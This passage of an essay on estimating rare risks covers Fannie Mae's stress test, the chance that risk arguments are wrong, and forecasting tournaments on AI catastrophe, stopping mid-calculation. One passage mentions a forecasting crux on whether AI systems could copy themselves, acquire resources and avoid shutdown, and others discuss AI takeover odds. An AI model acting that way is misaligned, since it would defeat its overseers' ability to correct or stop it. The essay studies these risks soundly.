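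OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. House prices in the scenario fell 11 percent from peak to trough, compared with about 18 percent in reality. They also rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. With the improved model and the actual fall in prices, the test would have shown a shortage of capital at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

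The companies would have passed even the improved test for most of the preceding years, because OFHEO counted only the loans already on their books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. OFHEO deliberately left out future loans. In 2002 Congress's audit office advised it against including them, since any assumption about them would be speculative.

Careless modeling does not explain all of this. By law, anyone with the relevant data had to be able to reproduce the test, so OFHEO published every equation, which made changes slow and cumbersome. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its budget, and the companies it regulated spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues think its staff would have been reluctant to make changes that might hurt those companies. They also do not consider the mild scenario a flaw in itself, because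 a test harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth.

There had been an early sign that passing the test depended on the details of the rule. At a July 2002 hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *OFHEO Risk-Based Capital Stress Test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2002), subcommittee chairman Richard Baker noted that Fannie Mae had fallen short when OFHEO applied a 1999 draft to figures from 1996 and 1997. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both easily passed the amended rule in 2002. Baker wanted to know what had changed, and another member, Ken Bentsen, replied that companies are supposed to manage their business to meet a rule. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a company can learn to satisfy a test while taking risks the test doesn't measure.

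### Stiglitz's defense

Fannie Mae later removed the study from its website, according to Econlib (2009), an economics blog. In 2011 the financial analyst Josh Rosner accused the company of hiring well-known economists to calm worries about its safety and using their papers for lobbying. *Joseph Stiglitz, Barney Frank Respond to 'Reckless Endangerment' Allegations* (Solman, 2011) includes the accusation and Stiglitz's reply.

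Stiglitz said that nobody had constrained the work, that the authors would have raised a strong warning if they had found a problem, and that Fannie Mae "lost its way" only after the study came out. The dates of the bad loans support the last point. But Frame and colleagues found that the companies' lending standards had loosened only modestly in their data, and the fall in house prices caused much of the damage. The study had also presented the capital rule as protection against a company taking more risk, because the company would then have to hold more capital. Its conclusion was supposed to apply to any company that passed the test, and Fannie Mae was still passing in 2008.

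Stiglitz also recalled that the tests "used the Great Depression as a benchmark", but that describes the budget office's test, which the study cited. The study's own simulations used interest rates from 1958 onward and loan losses from 1983 onward, and the study warned that the stress test might fail to reflect the chance of another depression.

Stiglitz argued that the government would have rescued a lender of Fannie Mae's size whether or not Congress had chartered it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that banks would at least have had more capital to absorb losses. Fannie Mae had to hold capital equal to as little as 0.45 percent of the mortgages it guaranteed, while a bank holding the same risk needed 4 percent.

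### Adding the chance of a mistake

The formula from *Probing the Improbable*, which the dam example used, shows how much a possible mistake matters here. This time X is the insolvency of the companies. It can happen with the study's argument sound (A) or unsound (not A). These two cases never overlap, so their probabilities add up, and each is the chance of the case multiplied by the chance of insolvency in that case:

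P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose P(X | A) is the study's one in 500,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 percent chance of insolvency if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000002 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000102

That is about one in 10,000, roughly 50 times the study's figure, and 98 percent of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The expected cost of guaranteeing $1 trillion rises from $2 million to about $100 million. The study's allowance for a tenfold error would have covered only a fifth of that.

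By the same numbers, someone who was 99 percent sure in 2002 that the argument was sound should give it about a 2 percent chance after the companies' insolvency, because nearly all the probability of failure came from the possibility that the argument was wrong. One failure can't strictly disprove a figure of one in 500,000, but a mistake in the argument is a far better explanation than bad luck.

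Ord and colleagues identify three ways an argument can fail: the background theory can be inadequate, the model can apply a good theory badly, or the calculations can contain a mistake. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model was too narrow. Fannie Mae's case looks similar, since nobody seems to have found an arithmetical error in the study, and more simulations would not have corrected it.

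### What a quiet record can rule out

People often support a low estimate by pointing out that nothing bad has happened so far. Statisticians use the rule of three to check how low an estimate such a record can support. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After n trials without the event, its probability per trial could still be as high as this, at 95 percent confidence.

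Eighty quiet years are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 3.75 percent a year, or almost a one-in-three chance over the next decade. Lowering that limit to one in 500,000 a year from the record alone would take 1.5 million quiet years. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, but conditions in American mortgage lending changed.

By this rule, three million simulated futures without the full stress scenario allow a probability of up to one in a million, which is below the study's one in 500,000. But that limit holds only inside the model. The simulations were all based on 42 years of interest rates, which contain only four separate decades. Four decades without the scenario could not by themselves rule out a probability of even 50 percent per decade. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.) Running more simulations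 measures the model's behavior more precisely but doesn't add historical data.

The rule gives only an upper limit. A campaigner would also be wrong to claim that eighty quiet years prove a 3.75 percent annual risk, since the same record is consistent with a risk of zero. To justify a lower estimate, an analyst needs another reason to think the event is rare, such as a model or an understanding of the mechanism, and that reason can be wrong.

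Models of rare events can fail badly. In August 2007, when computer-driven investment funds were losing money quickly, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, the probability of a loss at least that large on a given day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸. One such day would be expected about every 10¹³⁵ years, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

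Viniar may have been speaking loosely, but taken literally, his remark describes a model that could not have been right. A trader might be so confident in the normal distribution that she allows only one chance in a billion that it is wrong, and only one chance in a billion of a 25-standard-deviation day if it is. She would then put the total probability of such a day at about one in 10¹⁸, with almost all of it coming from the possibility that the model is wrong. A single such day should therefore convince even her that it is wrong. Extreme days are far more common in real markets than a normal distribution allows, so Stiglitz and colleagues were right to avoid it for interest rates. They had so little data on loan losses, however, that they assumed surprises there were normally distributed.

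### Can the formula inflate any risk?

Both 1 percent figures in the Fannie Mae example are guesses, and someone who wants a frightening result could choose higher ones. The table starts from the study's estimate of one in 500,000 and varies both guesses.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Insolvency if wrong: 0.1% | Insolvency if wrong: 1% | Insolvency if wrong: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
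| 1% | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so the objection is largely right. Nobody should quote "one in 10,000" as the true risk that Fannie Mae posed in 2002. But the table gives just as much reason to doubt the original figure, since the total stays close to it only in the top left corner. The total is less than twice the study's estimate only if the two guesses multiply to less than one in 500,000, for example if each is below about one in 700. Anyone who relies on the low number is already assuming this, usually without defending it.

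Ord and colleagues use expert error rates to narrow the guesses about how likely an argument is to be wrong. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 percent of its statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Many such errors would not change a conclusion, and a careful risk study may well do better than an average paper. But 1 percent is not an excessive estimate of the chance that a new economic model of a rare disaster is wrong.

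The probability of disaster if the argument is wrong is harder to estimate. A sensible starting point is the estimate one would have made without the argument. The United States had one Great Depression in the ten decades of the twentieth century, and one of the two government tests suggested that Fannie Mae would not survive ten years of such conditions. A 1 percent chance of insolvency over a decade therefore looks low, if anything.

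For many other fears, the starting point is close to zero. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works well for pencils but less well for fears that have a half-plausible mechanism, because people will disagree about the starting point and can't use the formula to settle it.

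Price notes that the probabilities risk managers need are often imprecise and contested, and have to be extracted from experts' qualitative judgments. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision-maker has to use these rough estimates anyway. Leaving the chance of a mistake out of the calculation amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is almost certainly less accurate than a rough estimate.

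A flawed argument might also have overestimated the risk, but an estimate of one in 500,000 could rise much further than it could fall. The effect reverses for very high estimates. If a model gives a disaster a 99.9 percent chance, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it is, the total falls to about 92 percent. Anyone who uses the formula to question reassuring estimates also has to accept it when it lowers alarming ones.

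Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety estimates at face value. If their method raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, someone with that much doubt should still put the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate.

The practical remedy is to find further arguments that do not share the same weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. Physicists took this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) examines the collider's risks from a legal standpoint. In Fannie Mae's case, the study and the stress test were not independent arguments, because the study assumed that the test was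 adequate and therefore failed when the test did.

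## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the forecasters' record

The economists who studied Fannie Mae had decades of interest rate data. Nobody has comparable data on AI causing human extinction, so most estimates of its probability are people's judgments. The second premise requires such an estimate to be reliable, which depends on how well those people can judge risks of this kind.

### The 2022 tournament

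From June through October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (32 of them in AI), forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two group sizes, but she also counts AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the group of 80 must be the experts.

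Participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, each mixed team looked at another team's work. The organizers gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately.

Rewarding accuracy about the year 2100 was harder. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit such questions poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, and those who predicted the others best got the best scores. Hadshar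 cites evidence that people who do well at this also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows yet whether they do well on questions about 2100.

In the median AI forecasts below, a catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
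| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is one in a million. This matches the dam engineers' figure, but it isn't based on an event tree, as theirs was. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'.

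The experts were not a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Only about 30 experts answered the AI questions, so a different 30 might have produced quite a different median.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that all these figures could be too high or too low. Karger still thought them worth publishing because policy debates already assume that these risks are large enough to matter, and few participants state the probability they are assuming.

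### Why discussion did not help

The organizers had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had moved the other much after four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about dates so distant that they won't be embarrassed if they are wrong.

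That explanation could apply to both sides, but one finding counts mainly against the worried side. The strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and AI risk as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project. The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the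 median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Different expectations about the events up to 2030 that the project examined do not explain most of it either. The institute asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Resolving one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Another strong crux was whether an independent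 evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the skeptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1 percent, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent.

The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Both put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at around 90 percent, where "powerful" meant better than humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a major fall in population.

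The institute attributes part of the gap to different general views about how the world works. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. Neither starting point is foolish, and learning the answers to questions about 2030 will not settle which one applies to 2100.

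### How people have used the low figures

There are few clear public examples of someone using these medians to dismiss concern about AI. The most direct is an online essay that quoted the skeptics' 0.12 percent as the superforecasters' P(doom), an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The writer argued that ignorance couldn't explain such a low number, because the forecasters had spent months hearing the best arguments of people who worry about AI.

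The essay is right about the effort. But the institute chose the skeptics for their skepticism, so their median cannot show what superforecasters in general believe. The tournament is a much better source for that. Its estimate of 0.38 percent is about three times the skeptics' median, even though it covers only extinction.

One participant in the project complained that people routinely misread it this way. The participant said the forecasters were asked about literal extinction, that many of the skeptics thought AI might well be the most important issue there is, and that their estimates would probably have risen since, because the project began just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The participant's own P(doom) was 20 to 30 percent, with less than 5 percent for extinction.

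The complaint is partly mistaken, because the question also covered a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. But the participant's main point is right. The definition leaves out a future in which AI takes control and keeps most people alive, so the 0.12 percent figure excludes an outcome that many people would call doom.

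Other people have quoted low figures without dismissing the risk. The blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) sides with the superforecasters because of their better track record, but still treats an AI attack on humanity as a real worry and places it among the more serious threats.

The superforecasters seem to have agreed. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid different existential risks, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. They gave nuclear risk the largest share only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was not yet spending anything on these risks. In the later project, many of the skeptics described their own low estimates as worryingly high.

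Well-known people tend to give much higher estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20 percent. Hubinger's ten-year figure is more than nine times the tournament experts' median for the period up to 2050. These higher estimates need as much supporting evidence as the 0.38 percent estimate does.

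### The record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be graded by the middle of 2025. Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was a gold-medal performance by AI systems in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

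| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a little under 4 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities for all four outcomes would raise this to about 65 to 1 if each group were a single forecaster and the outcomes were independent. But all four outcomes depended on how fast AI was improving in general, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

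Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. This may be partly because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons in 2024, while the median forecasts had been 320,000 tons from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. A forecaster who habitually expects new technology to disappoint would be more accurate about carbon capture but less accurate about AI.

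Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell a risk of 0.4 percent from one of 3 percent.

The institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions and small differences in accuracy, the comparison could have missed a weak link. But the results do not support claims that the best forecasters are either calmer or more worried than the rest.

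Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when comparing 18 months of more recent AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd also acknowledges having underestimated progress, with a prediction that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems. AI reached 94 percent in September.

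Experts have made larger mistakes than that. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI solved one of those in September 2026.

Todd's review covers one person's selection of forecasts, and not every forecast failed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 with the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62 percent and the actual score was 82 percent.

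Superforecasters have also sometimes expected faster progress than experts. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, points out that superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. Even the superforecasters' date may have been too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably drawn level with them by July 2026.

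Economic forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, did not expect AI to have large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and so far it has not. This matters for the argument about risk because skeptics expected both that AI would stay weak and that the world would change slowly even if AI advanced quickly.

### The case for deferring to the low figure

Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20 or 30 percent has to explain why so many careful people put it far lower. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about forecasting and had put the risk at 33 percent, takes this problem seriously in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). The forecasting tournament he discusses brought together subject experts and people with excellent forecasting records, and gave them incentives to be accurate. Alexander admits that it removed all the usual excuses for ignoring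 experts.

Alexander considers several possible reasons to discount the forecasts. One is that the incentives were bad, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, but the organizers paid mostly for other things, such as persuasive explanations and accurate forecasts of smaller events. Another is that the participants were not very good, but when they had solid historical data, for example on natural pandemics or global warming, both groups used it sensibly and reached similar answers. They disagreed mainly about things that had never happened.

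The forecasts might also have been out of date by 2023. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and GPT-4 had reportedly already cost $63 million to train. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most of them did not want to change their forecasts.

Alexander also sees consistency as a reason to defer to the experts. Most people wish that those who think the moon landing was faked would trust the experts over their own reasoning. Someone who wishes that but rejects the experts on AI because of a strong personal feeling is making an exception for themselves.

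The tournament provides further support. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual, so a lone thinker with a very different number should suspect their own judgment first. The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent. Among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, it was 0.24 percent. (Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, which may only show that they know each other well.)

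Long arguments about the future also warrant general distrust, because each step can seem plausible while the conclusion is wrong, and most such arguments have proved wrong. If an argument fails to persuade intelligent people whom the organizers chose for their past accuracy, that is evidence against it. The superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas many of the concerned experts had built careers around AI risk.

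Alexander was only partly convinced and lowered his estimate from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent. He did not lower it further mainly because of an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. McCluskey had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and one believed that nobody knew how an AI could ever understand causes. Alexander found it hard to defer to people after hearing such reasons, and added that the superforecasters and experts had not deferred to each other either.

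McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, so this is weak evidence about 169 people. Hadshar's summary of the teams' reasoning includes better arguments for a low estimate: killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice, millions of people live in remote places, and humans would fight back.

### What a poor record on AI changes

A forecaster who underestimated AI's performance at the Olympiad could still be right that the danger is low, because AI might not try to kill everyone or might fail if it did. If forecasters had disagreed only about AI progress, the surprises since 2022 should have brought their risk estimates much closer together. But the skeptics in the 2023 project were already about 90 percent confident that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and they still put the risk at 0.12 percent.

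The superforecasters' answers suggest that faster AI progress might raise their estimates of extinction risk. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor or would transform the world just as deeply. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. This comparison is rough because the new question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not say that AI had to be the cause, and the superforecasters had already put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1 percent.

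The record weakens one common reason for preferring the lower figure, that superforecasters are better at this. On the tournament's graded questions they were no more accurate overall than the experts, and they were less accurate on AI. The practical difficulty of killing everyone and the weakness of long arguments are still reasons to expect a low risk, but people have to judge those reasons on their merits, not on the superforecasters' track record. The record does not support Hubinger's 10 percent, and it supports the experts' 3 percent less than it might seem to, because the experts also underestimated AI and short-term accuracy did not predict views about the long run.

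Someone who cannot decide whom to believe can average the estimates, weighting each by the chance that it is right. Take the 2023 project, where both groups answered the same question. A person who is 90 percent sure of the skeptics' 0.12 percent, and otherwise accepts the concerned group's 20 percent, should put the risk at

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

That is about 18 times the skeptics' estimate. A person who is 90 percent sure the concerned group is right gets about 18 percent, only a tenth below that group's estimate.

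The result depends on which alternative estimate is used. Someone who thinks the concerned group exaggerated the risk tenfold would replace the 20 percent with 2 percent and get about 0.3 percent. But with 20 percent, the total stays below twice the skeptics' figure only if the person is more than 99.4 percent sure that the skeptics are right, and the forecasters' record on AI doesn't justify that much confidence.

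## How question wording and pooling set the published figure

The skeptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent are each the median of eleven people's answers to one carefully worded question. The Forecasting Research Institute is an AI risk aggregator, meaning it collects forecasts of AI harm or pools them into one figure, and publishes the result. If it had worded the question differently or pooled the answers by another rule, it might have gotten a very different figure from the same people.

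### Five percent or one in 15 million

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organizers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the organizers gave people from the same sample a new form that listed ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". According to the organizers' report, the median for extinction from any cause by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, which was 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

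Percentage and odds questions probably suggest different ranges to people. People asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, so 1 percent can feel like the smallest answer available. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, describes an earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 in which the most common answer was about 1 percent and the median about 15 percent. Some people who answered 1 percent may have meant "almost impossible". The odds form pushes estimates lower, because anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than a particular baby becoming president has to write a number above 10 million.

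The organizers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. Another survey could separate their effects by giving the lightning example as 0.0003 percent, or by asking for odds after listing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

The lower answer is no more believable than the higher one. If the yearly risk stayed constant, one chance in 15 million by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. Few respondents can have meant that. The public's answers are a poor basis for reassurance or alarm.

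The effect may be smaller for experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had thought about these risks before the tournament and superforecasters have a lot of practice at estimating probabilities. But the organizers tested the odds form only on the public, and even a much weaker effect would matter. If it lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 100, their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 would be 0.03 percent instead of 3 percent.

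Experts give inconsistent answers to differently worded questions. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It also asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should not have received a higher median estimate, but it did.

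The published figure also depends on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70 percent chance of extinction or a severe loss of human power. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the question covered only the risk if AI development continued unimpeded.

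### A hundred billion to one

Superforecasters' reported estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38 percent, is the median of 88 answers. Leaving out answers of exactly zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Reporting only the median makes it sound like a shared view, but many of the superforecasters would consider it far too high or far too low.

The AI experts' answers were closer together. Nearly all of the 29 who answered put the probability between one in 1,000 and near certainty. For extinction by 2030, however, their highest answer was roughly 10 billion times their lowest.

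The zeros are hard to interpret. A forecaster who answers zero may think that AI cannot cause extinction, or may have rounded down from one in a billion. Some pooling rules give very different results for zero and for one in a billion, even though the difference would hardly matter in a conversation.

### Combining five forecasts

Suppose five people estimate the chance of an AI disaster at 0.001, 0.01, 0.4, 5 and 20 percent. The median is the middle answer, 0.4 percent. The mean is the sum divided by five, about 5.1 percent.

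Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To pool five forecasts, one multiplies their odds and takes the fifth root:

pooled odds = (0.00001 × 0.0001 × 0.00402 × 0.0526 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0022

That converts back to a probability of about 0.22 percent. The mean of the same five answers is 23 times as high.

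The table shows what happens if one person changes their mind.

| Rule | Original forecasts | Lowest falls to one in 10 billion | Highest rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Mean | 5.1% | 5.1% | 13.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% | 0.022% | 0.32% |

The median is popular because no single person can move it far by giving a silly answer, making a typing error or exaggerating on purpose. It has also worked fairly well in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports weak evidence that the tournament's medians beat a rule that always predicts no change, which individual forecasters failed to do. The medians did not beat a rule that extends past trends. But the median ignores how far away the other answers are. In the example, it would still be 0.4 percent if the two most worried people were certain of disaster.

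The mean follows from the rules of probability if one of the five people is right and nobody knows which. Each answer then has a one in five chance of being right, and weighting the answers by that chance gives 5.1 percent. This is the same calculation as weighting the skeptics and the concerned group by the chance that each is right. Under the same assumption, the mean also gives the correct expected loss, so it is a natural choice for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. But the 20 percent answer contributes 4 of the 5.1 points, so anyone who uses the mean needs some reason to take that answer seriously.

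The geometric mean of odds reflects differences that barely affect the mean, such as the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. Its weakness is that it is sensitive to people who are extremely confident that nothing will happen. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other four people think, so the organizer has to decide what to do with zeros. Replacing them with one in a million gives a higher result than replacing them with one in a trillion.

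The choice between median and mean also matters in real surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the broader extinction question in the 2023 expert survey, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A writer could accurately cite the median to calm readers or the mean to frighten them.

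### Pushing the pooled figure further

Some forecasting organizers also extremise the pooled figure, which means moving it away from 50 percent. They raise the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2.5, a forecast of 3 percent becomes about 0.017 percent:

(0.03/0.97)^2.5 ≈ 0.00017

The reason for this is that different people often know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds on an election, and each finds a separate clue that favors the same candidate by three to one. Each gives that candidate a 75 percent chance, so the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds all give 75 percent. But someone who had both clues would multiply the two ratios and get odds of nine to one, or 90 percent. Squaring the pooled odds of three to one gives the same answer.

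This works because the two people started from even odds. Suppose instead they start from a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster, and each finds a separate clue that raises the estimate to 3 percent. Someone with both clues should put the chance at about 49 percent. Squaring the odds gives about 0.1 percent, so extremising moves the forecast in the wrong direction. An organizer could extremise away from the starting estimate instead of from 50 percent, but for AI catastrophe the starting estimate is a large part of what people disagree about.

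Organizers can choose the power for ordinary short-term questions by checking which one would have given the best scores in the past, but nobody has a set of graded extinction questions to check against. A power of 2.5 turns the median of 0.4 percent in the earlier example into almost exactly one in a million. A publisher could therefore get either 5.1 percent or one in a million from the same five answers, and could defend each step with a standard argument.

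### Rewards for accuracy about rare events

A forecaster also has to have some reason to think carefully about very low probabilities, and the usual scoring rules provide little. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 percent. Under the Brier rule, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, the expected score of someone who answers 1 percent is

0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099

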